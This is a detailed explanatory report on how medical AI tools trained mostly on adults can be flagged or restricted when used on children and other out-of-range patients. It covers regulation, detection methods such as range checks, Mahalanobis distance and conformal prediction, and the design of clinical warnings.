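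The exemption is a weak way to inform clinicians because developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and those who think it does need not apply to the FDA. A developer could therefore omit the population information without any regulator noticing. From 28 December, if the same software is part of a certified health record, ONC will not require the information either.

### Duties in the European Union

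The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a device's instructions to specify, as appropriate, the "patient target group or groups". It does not prescribe a format. Because the requirement concerns the patients the device is intended for, a manufacturer can comply without telling users who was in the training data. Some older devices can stay on the market under the previous directive until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

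The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places stricter duties on developers of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The developer's instructions must give, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

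That last duty depends on what the developer says the system is for. A company that sold an X-ray program for all ages would struggle to justify training data without children. If it limited the program to adults, the lack of data from children would no longer be a problem under the Act. The program would work no better for children, but the hospital would at least know that it was not intended for them.

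These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so a clinician in December 2026 cannot rely on the Act to find out who was in a model's training data. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly.

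The Act will also require hospitals to use high-risk systems according to their instructions. An age limit in those instructions could therefore be more binding than one on a US label, because American doctors may legally use a device off-label when they judge it right for a patient.

### Could age labels leave children with fewer tools?

Many paediatric specialists want regulators to make age statements mandatory. A clinician who sees no age limit may assume that a tool works for everyone. The manufacturer is best placed to correct that assumption because it knows which patients the tool was tested on, or can find out more cheaply than thousands of hospitals working separately.

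Hunter and colleagues reply that companies may simply print "not for children" on the label. The label would be clear, but it would formally exclude children who had previously only been missing from the data, and they would be no closer to having a tool that works for them. Hunter and colleagues therefore argue that labelling must come with financial and regulatory support.

The number of children needed for testing makes this outcome plausible. Walston and colleagues give a figure of about 1,400 patients per group for a disease that affects one in ten, so a company that wanted separate results for babies, younger children and teenagers would need about 4,200 children. If only 3% had the disease, as with collapsed lung in the Korean study, it would need nearly 14,000. It could test fewer by seeking out children with the disease, but it would still need more than 400 of them.

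A company may gain little from all this work because children account for so few imaging examinations, while printing a three-word exclusion on a label costs almost nothing. The company might also prefer to exclude children because a clear exclusion could help it defend itself if a child were harmed.

An exclusion for children would protect a baby from a program that mislabels a healthy heart as enlarged. But if the company had tested nobody under 18, a hospital might also switch off a tool that works well in 16-year-olds. If it were a triage tool, the hospital would then have the adults-only queue described earlier.

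US drug law has faced the same problem. Drug labels have long had to include a section on use in children, but many companies wrote only that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children had not been established. In 1997 Congress began letting companies earn six more months without generic competition by studying their drugs in children at the FDA's request. In 2003 it gave the FDA the power to require such studies for many new drugs. This history supports Hunter and colleagues' view that a label alone does not pay for research.

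The drug incentives would not work as well for AI. Six months of protection from generic copies is worth little to a software company whose rivals build their own models. The FDA waives its application fee for devices intended solely for children, and regulators could extend the waiver to companies that add children to an adult product's intended use. A public body could also collect a large set of children's images and test any company's model on it, which would spread the cost of finding the patients across many products.

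A doctor who reads "Not for patients under 18" on a label learns that the company does not intend the tool for children, but not whether the company tested it on children and found that it failed or never tested it on them. "Not tested in patients under 18" describes the evidence and leaves the doctor room for judgement. A regulator could require companies to state the tested ages separately from the intended ages. Companies could still exclude children, but they would have to disclose whether they had any evidence for doing so.

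A mandatory statement would probably reduce the number of devices labelled for children at first. Companies that now write "patients of all ages" without having tested any children would have to test their devices in children or withdraw the claim, and many would withdraw it. Some of that drop would not mean fewer working devices for children, because a model labelled for all ages may not work in babies.

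## How can software tell that a patient falls outside a model's range?

Software can run a range check, which compares the patient's recorded age, sex, weight or pregnancy status with the model's stated population. It can also use out-of-distribution detection, which examines the scan or other input for signs that it is unlike the training data. A range check is usually much more accurate for detecting an age mismatch, because nearly every hospital record contains a date of birth. Neither method shows whether the model's output is correct.

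### Checking the record

A range check for age takes four steps:

1. The software looks up the age limits for the version of the model in use, ideally from a coded record like the one described earlier.
2. It finds the patient's date of birth and the date of the scan, and calculates the patient's age on that day.
3. It compares the age with the limits.
4. It returns "inside", "outside" or "cannot tell".

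Developers need to include "cannot tell" as a possible result, because software that treats a missing age as "inside" the model's range will never warn clinicians that the patient's age might be outside it. In VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese research collection of adult chest X-rays, 13,772 of the 18,000 images have no age, according to *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026). Hospital records should have far fewer missing ages, since staff use the date of birth to identify patients.

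A wrong birth date is worse than a missing one because it can lead the software to accept a patient outside the model's range. If staff enter 1 January 1900 as a placeholder for an unidentified child, the software will calculate an age of 126 and accept the child as an adult, unless the model also has an upper age limit. If staff file a scan under another patient's name, the software will use that patient's age. Misfiling seems to be rare. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites an average rate of 0.075% for X-rays at one hospital, or about 1 in 1,300.

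Other details in an image file can be much less reliable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a text field describing the X-ray gave the direction of the view in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. In 2.9% of those, the text would have led software to treat a side view as a frontal one. A range check that depends on such fields would often have to return "cannot tell".

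A baby born early has an age counted from birth and a corrected age counted from the due date. Six months after birth, a baby born 12 weeks early is 26 weeks old but has a corrected age of only 14 weeks. If a model's lower limit is six months, this baby is within the range by age from birth but well below it by corrected age. The developer has to state which age the limit refers to, and the software needs a record of how early the baby was born, which staff may have entered only in the mother's notes.

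Weight and pregnancy are harder to check than age because they change. A baby's weight roughly doubles in the first five months, so an old measurement can put the baby on the wrong side of a 10 kg limit. A blank pregnancy field may mean that the patient is not pregnant or that nobody asked.

### Silent labels and sharp limits

The software also needs a stated range to check against. As described earlier, 565 of 948 FDA labels for AI devices did not mention age, so for those devices an age check would have to return "cannot tell" for every patient. The software could try to use the ages of the patients in the manufacturer's tests instead, but the public documents on most devices leave those out too.

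A label that mentions age may not give software a number to check. An FDA form for the triage program BriefCase-Triage does give one, limiting it to "adults or transitional adolescents age 18 and older". Another triage program's label covers only "adult patients", while the age groups in its test started at 22, according to Innolitics' *Radify Triage*. Software that treats "adult" as 18 and over would accept a 19-year-old, although the test results include nobody that young.

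Any single limit produces odd results near the boundary. A check set at 18 warns about a patient the day before her eighteenth birthday but not the day after, though her chest has not changed. The check works as designed, but it uses a legal boundary when the model depends on anatomy.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection can help when the record doesn't contain the relevant fact. Before an imaging model produces a score, it converts the scan into a list of numbers called features, which summarise its shapes and textures. A distance-based detector measures how far a new scan's features are from those of the training scans. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

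D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new scan's list of features, and μ lists the average of each feature across the training scans. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.

Height and weight can stand in for two features. Suppose that in the training adults they have a correlation of 0.8, so tall people tend to be heavy. If a patient is *a* standard deviations from the average height and *b* from the average weight, the formula becomes

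D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) ÷ 0.36

A man who is two standard deviations above average in both height and weight has a distance of 2.1. A man who is two above in height and two below in weight has a distance of 6.3. Each man's height and weight are common enough separately, but very few training patients were as tall and as light as the second man.

The developer must then choose what distance triggers a flag. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, flagged any image whose measure was more than three standard deviations from the training average. If the measure follows a bell curve, this rule flags about 0.3% of images that resemble the training data. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar images.

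The method also assumes that the features reflect whatever makes the new patient different, but nothing in training makes a model learn features it doesn't need for its task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three trained classes with an AUROC of only 54%, barely better than chance. The network could do its task without learning how dogs differ from cats. In the same way, a model trained to find pneumonia in adults may never learn what distinguishes a child's chest.

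Developers could choose features that help a detector recognize children's scans, but they would need children's scans to choose them. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds.

### Using the model's own confidence

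A simpler detector uses the probabilities that the model already produces. The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability that the model gives to any of its possible answers:

confidence = max over all answers c of p(c | x)

If the model gives 55% to pneumonia, 35% to normal and 10% to tuberculosis, its confidence is 55%. The software flags the scan if the confidence is below a chosen threshold, say 70%.

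This method fails when a model gives an unfamiliar patient a confident score, which happens often. The invented heart-size model described earlier gave a healthy newborn with a ratio of 0.55 a score of 92%, so the software would not flag the baby. It would flag an adult with a ratio of 0.50, who scored 50%, even though the training data included such adults. Li and colleagues argue that these detectors treat uncertainty about which answer is right as uncertainty about whether the patient belongs to the training population. The threshold also does not guarantee that the software will flag the right patients.

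### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, though a narrower one than it may seem. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, and a larger set signals more doubt. A developer who wants the set to contain the right answer for 90% of patients could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use in training. These are the calibration patients.
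2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new patient, include every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30, which is 1 − 0.70.

The patient with 55% for pneumonia, 35% for normal and 10% for tuberculosis would get the set "pneumonia or normal". The guarantee is that

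P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. It holds however poor the model is, because a poor model simply produces larger sets. But it requires the calibration patients and the new patients to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration groups that a developer might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky group can give poor results.

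The guarantee can fail when a model is used at a different hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Four of the models met that target on patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different dataset, the sets contained the right answer only 21–25% of the time.

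The guarantee also applies to patients on average, not to each group. If 4% of patients are children, software could meet a 90% target by being right for 93% of adults and only 20% of children. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a similar example with skin colour. In the paper's experiment on seven skin conditions, the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for melanoma.

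Developers can fix this by calibrating separately on each group, but they need enough patients in every combination of characteristics. In an experiment on tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues restored the target at new hospitals by recalibrating on 1,000 local images. The software must also know which group a patient belongs to, so a separate guarantee for babies requires the patient's date of birth, just as a range check does.

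Sets of possible answers are of little use to a clinician when a model answers only yes or no, as many medical models do. A set containing both answers is always correct but gives the clinician no information. Mehrtens and colleagues note that software could meet a target of 90% correct sets by returning both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%.

### Tests with children as the unfamiliar group

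Detectors recognise the wrong kind of scan much more reliably than they recognise a child's scan. Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, trained a network on 112,120 chest X-rays, mostly of adults, to separate healthy from abnormal ones, then used its features to detect unfamiliar images. The detector caught 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays, such as CT scans, and wrongly flagged under 1% of the adult X-rays. It caught 85.4% of the children's X-rays in the Guangzhou collection, but in that test it wrongly flagged 14.9% of the adult X-rays.

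Even that result may have little to do with age. The same detector flagged 85.2% of X-rays from a hospital in Spain, where most of the patients were adults. The children's X-rays also came from a different hospital than the training images, so the detector may have been responding to the equipment or the way staff took the images. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that a flag indicates a change without identifying what changed.

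The researchers also used the detector to monitor a simulated stream of 100 X-rays a day. By keeping a running total of small deviations, they detected within a day that children's X-rays had begun to make up 3–5% of the stream, though the method also raised some false alarms before the change. Such monitoring could alert a hospital that its mix of patients has shifted, but it would not identify which patients are children.

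In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on brain scans. They trained a model on 274 scans to sort adults' brain tumours into two grades. Their own detector used a second network to estimate how probable a scan's features were, given the training data. They tested it on 155 new scans of adults and on several unfamiliar groups, including 99 scans of children with brain tumours.

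| Unfamiliar group | AUROC | Adult scans wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of the abdomen or lower spine | 100% | 0% |
| Children with brain tumours | 81% | 72% |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 60% | 85% |

To catch 95% of the children, the detector would have to flag nearly three-quarters of the adults the model was designed for. Across the whole benchmark, the new detector had an AUROC of 85%. Simpler methods did worse, with 81% for the Mahalanobis distance and 47% for the model's own confidence, which is no better than guessing. But on a benchmark of small images of other organs, confidence reached 86%. A good result on one set of images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which compares 24 methods on 14 medical datasets, also cautions against choosing a detector by its results on ordinary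 photographs.

### Why a date of birth does better

When few scans are of children, most of a detector's flags are wrong, for the same reason that most of a model's flags are wrong when a disease is rare. Suppose 4% of scans are of children, the share AuntMinnie reports for US imaging. In 1,000 scans, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity flags 38 of the 40 scans of children. It also flags 5% of the 960 adult scans, or 48, so 48 of its 86 flags are wrong.

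The table applies the test results above to the same 1,000 scans. The last row assumes that one date of birth in 1,000 is wrong and that every error puts the patient on the wrong side of the limit.

| Method | Children flagged (of 40) | Adults flagged (of 960) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| Zamzmi and colleagues' X-ray detector | 34 | 143 | 19% |
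| Lotfi and colleagues' detector, set to catch 95% of children | 38 | 687 | 5% |
| Date of birth | 40 | 1 | 98% |

The X-ray detector would raise 177 flags to find 34 children. It makes little sense to estimate a patient's age group from an image when the software can look up the age in the record. Detectors are more useful for problems that the record does not show, such as a scan of the wrong body part, severe blurring, or the unusual head positions that caused the radiotherapy model described earlier to fail. A hospital can run both kinds of check and report them separately, so that clinicians don't miss an age warning among flags about image quality.

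### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Software that recognises every child can still miss most of a model's errors. Suppose a model trained on adults is used on 40 children and 960 adults, and is wrong about 20% of the children and 5% of the adults. Flagging every child would catch the 8 errors in children but miss the other 48 of the 56 errors, which are in adults. It would also flag 32 children whose results are correct.

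We don't know how often real detectors miss the patients on whom a model fails. The two tests above counted how many children the detectors recognised, but not how many of the model's wrong results they missed. The kidney study comes closest to measuring this. At the second site, the sets left out the right answer for at least three-quarters of patients, though they were meant to include it for 90%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes the same gap in research on image classifiers in general, where researchers use similar scores to spot unfamiliar inputs and to predict wrong outputs but usually test the two abilities separately.

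An ultrasound study shows that an age limit can be a very poor match for a model's real limits. In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) trained models to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, on more than 10,000 heart ultrasounds from adults at Stanford. They then tested the models on 5,796 images of patients aged up to 18, using the Dice score to compare the models' outlines with experts'.

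| Age | Images tested | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 304 | 0.84–0.85 |
| 1–2 years | 442 | Above 0.90 |
| 3–5 years | 702 | Above 0.90 |
| 6–12 years | 1,982 | Above 0.90 |
| 13–18 years | 2,366 | Above 0.90 |

A range check with a minimum age of 18 would flag every image except those of 18-year-olds, but only 304 of the 5,796 images (about 5%) came from the age group in which the models did clearly worse.

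Fischer and Özkan Elsen also tested whether the models' uncertainty was highest where their outlines were wrong. They correlated a map of each model's uncertainty with a map of its errors, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. In infants, the correlation was 0.39 for a group of ten networks, with uncertainty measured by how much the networks disagreed. It was 0.52 for the researchers' own method, which is meant to become less certain as images depart from the training data. Rescaling the confidence on adult data raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.62.

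The new method is therefore better at pointing to the doubtful part of an outline. But the study set no threshold for flagging whole images, so it does not show how many bad outlines a warning would miss. Fischer and Özkan Elsen acknowledge that their measure may not yet be good enough to use as an alert by itself.

A range check can also make the opposite error and accept a patient when the training data included few similar patients. UKA-CXR, a German collection of intensive care X-rays, counts as an adult dataset, yet Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give its age range as 0 to 111. The average age is 66, with a standard deviation of 16. If the ages followed a bell curve, only about one patient in 700 would be under 18. A check that used the lowest and highest ages in the training data would still accept a baby.

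Models also differ in how much their performance drops on unfamiliar patients. In the comparison by Inácio and colleagues, AUROC on the same children's X-rays fell by 10 to 41 points, depending on the model and training method. A check on the date of birth would have given the same warning for all of them, however much their performance fell.

### Combinations of characteristics

A range check that tests each characteristic separately can accept a patient whose combination of characteristics is almost absent from the training data. For example, if a model was trained on 10,000 adults, of whom 5% are over 80, half are women and 2% weigh less than 45 kg, a woman of 84 who weighs 42 kg passes all three checks. If the characteristics were independent, the training data would contain about five people like her (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02). The true number is probably higher, because very old women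 are more likely than other adults to be light, but the three percentages alone are not enough to calculate it.

The developer could publish a count for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six age bands, two sexes and three weight bands make 36 groups. If each group needs about 139 patients with the disease, as estimated earlier, the developer would need about 5,000 of them to measure sensitivity well in every group. Publishing small counts could also make individual patients easier to identify.

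Alternatively, software could apply the Mahalanobis formula to the recorded characteristics, as in the example of the tall, light man. This needs only the averages and the covariance matrix, which reveal little about any one patient. It works best when the measurements roughly follow a bell curve, so it suits height and weight better than pregnancy, which is either present or absent. It would work poorly for a training population of babies and pensioners, because no patient would be near the average age.

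### Accuracy by age band

Software could return the model's tested accuracy for patients of the same age instead of a yes or no. It would calculate the patient's age as before, find the matching row in a table like the one in the earlier invented chest X-ray record, and return the result with the number of patients it was based on. For the 84-year-old woman in that example, it would return the low sensitivity for her age group and the small number of cases used to measure it, whereas a yes-or-no check would have accepted her without a warning. For a baby, the software would return "not tested".

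Age bands have to be narrow where accuracy changes quickly. FDA's *Pediatric Medical Devices* divides patients under 22 into newborns up to 28 days, infants up to two years, children up to 12 and adolescents. In the ultrasound study, accuracy was lower in the first year and recovered in the second, so a single figure for the FDA's infant band would have understated the problem in the youngest infants. Laborie and colleagues found the largest losses in accuracy below the age of two, which suggests using several bands for that age group and perhaps only one for teenagers.

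A table still gives only an average for each group. Fischer and Özkan Elsen found that accuracy varied much more among infants than among older children, so a score of 0.84 includes both good and poor outlines. A detector might help to separate them, and this would be easier among infants than across all patients because poor outlines are more common in infants. The table also reflects the hospitals where the developer ran the test, so a hospital with different equipment would need its own figures. Collecting enough patients in rare age groups could take years.

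## Where and in what form could the warning appear?

A warning could appear as a link to the model card, a standing label beside the score, a note about the particular patient, or an interruptive alert (a pop-up that clinicians must answer or dismiss before continuing). Software could also withhold the score. In two trials, clinicians responded to pop-ups about five to ten times as often as to passive messages. But clinicians dismiss most pop-ups, and showing one for every out-of-range score could produce hundreds a day in an emergency department.

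### One X-ray and five displays

Suppose a four-year-old girl arrives at the emergency department of a general hospital with a fever and a cough. An adult-only program analyses her chest X-ray, shades her heart on the image and returns "enlarged heart, 41%". The emergency doctor sees this before a radiologist has read the X-ray. The output is much like that of the Lunit program described earlier. Its developer trained the version tested in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* on 262,445 adult X-rays.

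| Form | What the doctor sees | System that must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Link | "About this model", which opens the model card | The vendor's application supplies the link; the image viewer or health record shows it |
| Standing label | "For patients aged 18 and over", on every result | The vendor's application |
| Patient-specific note | "Patient is 4. Program not tested under 18." | Whichever system has both the patient's age and the model's limits |
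| Interruptive alert | The same words in a window the doctor has to close | Usually the health record |
| Withheld output | "No result: patient under 18" | The vendor's application, or the software that sends it images |

### Links and standing labels

A link helps only a doctor who already suspects a problem, and the card it opens may not give the patients' ages. The doctor treating the girl has only minutes, and finding the ages elsewhere can take several steps. In an example invented by the American College of Radiology, Doctor X has to check the FDA summary, then the user manual, and then ask the manufacturer for the ages and sizes of the patients used to test a chest X-ray program.

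A standing label saves the doctor a click, and a vendor can add one without knowing anything about the patient. But a label warning that the model was not trained on children fails because it also appears on every adult's result. If 4% of scans are of children, the label is irrelevant to 24 patients in 25, and staff soon stop noticing it. Changing the design may only help for a while. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that once staff get used to a font or format, "the same problem will just happen".

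### A note about this patient

A patient-specific note appears only when the patient is outside the model's range, so the doctor doesn't have to compare the girl's age with a limit. The software must check whether each patient is within that range and show the note wherever the doctor reads the score. If the vendor's application puts the note in the radiologists' image viewer but sends only "enlarged heart, 41%" to the health record, the emergency doctor won't see it.

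A passive note is easy to ignore, even in the right place. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of telling staff at neurology clinics that a model had rated a patient as being at raised risk of a suicide attempt. One displayed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel summarising the patient, and the other added a pop-up. Staff decided to assess the patient's risk in 12 of 307 encounters (4%) with the panel message alone and 121 of 289 (42%) with the pop-up as well.

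A trial in cancer clinics, *Randomized Comparison of Electronic Health Record Alert Types in Eliciting Responses*, found a similar gap. The alert asked whether the clinician would be surprised if the patient died within six months. Clinicians answered yes or no in 94.8% of encounters when a pop-up appeared as they opened the chart, and in 90.1% when they had to answer before closing the chart. They answered in only 19.7% when the question was behind a small yellow banner at the side of the screen.

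Both trials counted only responses. A doctor can read "Program not tested under 18" and discount the score without clicking anything, so these figures probably understate how many doctors would take in a passive note. They still show that a hospital can't assume most doctors will.

### What a pop-up adds

A pop-up makes the doctor treating the girl close a window before using the score. It can still fail if the doctor closes it without reading it, or if it appears at the wrong moment. In the cancer clinics, clinicians at first put off answering in 31.7% of encounters when the question appeared as they opened the chart, and in 10.9% when it appeared before they closed it. But for the girl, a warning on closing the chart could come after the doctor had ordered a heart scan. The best moment is probably when the score first appears.

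A click also doesn't prove that the doctor has acted. Staff answered the pop-up by choosing to assess in 121 encounters, but Walsh and colleagues found a written risk assessment for only 63 of them. Those 63 were 22% of all encounters with a pop-up, still well above the 8% recorded in the same clinics a year earlier. With the passive message the figure was 4%, so there was no sign that it worked better than no message.

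The opposite change, from a pop-up to a passive message, did no measurable harm in a University of Iowa study. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes a reminder about drugs that doctors had paused for more than 48 hours. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months, but the typical pause hardly changed, at 81.5 hours before and 85.6 hours after.

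Other pop-ups do seem to change care. Of 13 randomised trials in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, eight found that alerts improved prescribing, although ten of the 13 did not report what happened to patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied a pop-up for nurses in two emergency departments. After it was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The study compared two periods, so other changes in care may have contributed. That alert was also a stronger prompt than a population warning, because it instructed staff to call a team together, while a population warning is mostly advice to be careful.

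### Overrides and repetition

Staff override an alert when they dismiss it without doing what it suggests. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that one institution recorded 3.7 million pop-ups from about 1,500 alerts in the first half of 2023. Eleven of those alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems for warnings about drug interactions.

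Alerts have also worked poorly in paediatric care. IVTEAM's *PICC dressing change alert development* describes a pop-up that reminded neonatal intensive care staff to change the dressing on a newly placed central line. It appeared 617 times in six months and led to 11 actions. HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* describes a two-year-old boy in intensive care at a Stanford children's hospital whose record listed an antibiotic allergy. In one month, staff overrode more than 100 alerts about drugs that might cross-react with that antibiotic. The case report attributed complications in his care to these alerts, which had no good evidence behind them.

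Providers seem to pay less attention to each alert as the number per encounter rises, according to research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support*. Letting staff postpone an alert may not help. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing saved providers no time, partly because the alert came back. The study suggests showing an alert no more than two or three times per encounter.

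*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may have good reasons to override an alert, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after seeing too many. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue. It recommends looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

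That measure would suit population warnings better than the override rate. If a doctor reads the warning about the girl, decides to ignore the score and closes the window, the software would probably log an override, even though the doctor did what the hospital wanted.

### How many warnings would an emergency department produce?

No study seems to have counted population warnings in a mixed department, but a rough estimate is possible. It assumes that:

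- The department has 200 visits a day, and 20% of the patients (40) are children, close to their share of the US population.
- The health record calculates three adult-only risk scores for every patient, once an hour during a four-hour stay.
- One child in ten has an X-ray that an adult-only program analyses.
- Only one member of staff sees each warning.

Warnings a day = visits × share of children × [(scores × calculations per visit) + share with an X-ray]

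= 200 × 0.20 × [(3 × 4) + 0.1] = 484

That is about 20 an hour. The total is proportional to the number of children, and it would double if both a nurse and a doctor had to dismiss each warning. It leaves out adults outside a model's range, such as pregnant women. The hospital could reduce it a great deal by changing the rule:

| When the warning appears | Warnings a day |
|---|---|
| Every time software calculates an out-of-range score | 484 |
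| Once per model per visit | 124 |
| Once per visit | 40 |
| Only when an adult-only model flags the child | About 7 |

The bottom row assumes that each risk score flags 5% of children and that the X-ray program flags 19%, as in the 2022 Korean study.

The warnings would take little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. At that rate, 484 warnings a day would take about 40 minutes across the whole department. But they would equal more than a quarter of that health system's inpatient pop-ups, and nearly all would carry the same message.

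Software can move from the top row to the one below it by using a refractory period, a set time after an alert during which further scores trigger no new alerts. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* modelled periods of 12 and 24 hours for a children's intensive care unit. Both are longer than most emergency visits, so staff would usually see one warning per model during a visit.

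Showing the warning only when a model flags something keeps the count to seven a day, but it gives clinicians no warning when the model wrongly finds nothing. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that one adult-trained program had a sensitivity as low as 19% when used to triage children for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. At that sensitivity, a warning tied to the program's flags would not have appeared for about four in five of the children with the disease. Showing one warning per visit that lists all the affected scores is probably a better compromise. If a score arrives later, the software could add it to the list without interrupting the clinician again.

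### Withholding the score

If the software withholds its score, the doctor can't be misled by a result such as "enlarged heart, 41%", but also loses any correct findings. An empty space may look like a normal result, so the software should display a notice that it gave no result, with the reason.

No published account seems to describe a hospital product that displays a note beside a score when the patient is outside the model's training population. Some deployed products instead enforce a limit by withholding results or refusing to start.

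BoneXpert, which estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, is the best-documented hospital example. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) reported that more than 200 hospitals used it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *BoneXpert* page lists Greater Glasgow and Clyde as a user since January 2022. The program checks the shape and density of each bone and gives no bone age if fewer than eight bones pass. It also rejects images that are too blurred or too heavily sharpened.

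BoneXpert rejected 59 of 14,036 X-rays (0.4%) because too few bones passed. These typically showed abnormal bones, a badly placed hand or poor image quality. It rejected another 80 for excessive sharpening, which a hospital can avoid by changing its image settings. Martin and colleagues added the check because they did not expect users to know the software's limits. But the check examines the image, not the date of birth, so it is a form of out-of-distribution detection and doesn't show how well an age limit would work.

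The clearest age limit is in a consumer product, the Apple Watch. According to Apple's instructions, the watch's ECG app is not intended for people under 22. 9to5Mac reports that younger users see a message about the limit and cannot finish setting up the app, although the wording suggests they can continue. They can get past the limit by entering a false age. According to MacTrast's *Here's How Hypertension Alerts Work on the Apple Watch*, a user who has logged a current pregnancy in the Health app cannot switch on the watch's high blood pressure notifications. This block does not work if she hasn't logged the pregnancy.

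A hospital could apply an age limit before the program receives the image, using the software that routes scans to programs. Mindbowser's *Radiology Clinical Decision Support* describes filtering by scan type, body part and age as a common pattern. Mindbowser builds such systems, so this is a supplier's impression and not a survey. deepc, another supplier, routes scans by the descriptive fields in the image file and acknowledges that inconsistent fields can cause errors. Such an error could send the girl's X-ray to the adult program.

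### When nobody reads the output

A triage tool may not show anyone a score. If an adult-only tool misses a collapsed lung on the girl's X-ray, the emergency doctor sees only that the report is taking a long time. A note attached to her image would appear only when a radiologist opened it, after the delay.

Unlike some triage tools, Lunit's program marks suspicious images in the viewer without reordering the queue or removing images from it, according to its FDA summary on Innolitics. A warning could appear beside the mark, but if the program found nothing, there would be no mark to put it beside.

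The warning could appear in a column of the reading list, which would show one of three entries for each scan: "flagged", "analysed, not flagged" or "not analysed: under 18". The last entry would stop staff from taking a missing flag for a normal result, the mistake Sammer heard about. It would not by itself shorten the child's wait, but a radiologist could use it to pick out the children's scans and look at them sooner.

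The problem is more serious when software replaces a radiologist. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink analyses adults' chest X-rays and signs off, without a radiologist, those it classifies as normal. If the girl's X-ray reached it by mistake and was reported as normal, no radiologist would see the image or any attached warning. For such a program, the age check has to come before the analysis.

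### "Not tested" or "less accurate"?

A warning that says "not tested in children" is correct when nobody has measured the program's accuracy at the patient's age. Saying "less accurate in children" requires a measurement, and can still mislead if accuracy varies by age or finding.

A warning that the program is "less accurate in children" would be too broad for the girl. When Shin and colleagues left out heart size and the children aged two and under, the Lunit program's sensitivity rose from 67.2% to 86.4%, and the share of its flags that were right rose from 57.7% to 79.7%. A four-year-old's doctor could therefore have reasonable confidence in many of the program's findings, but not in its judgement of her heart. The doctor also couldn't tell from such a general warning whether to expect false alarms or missed disease.

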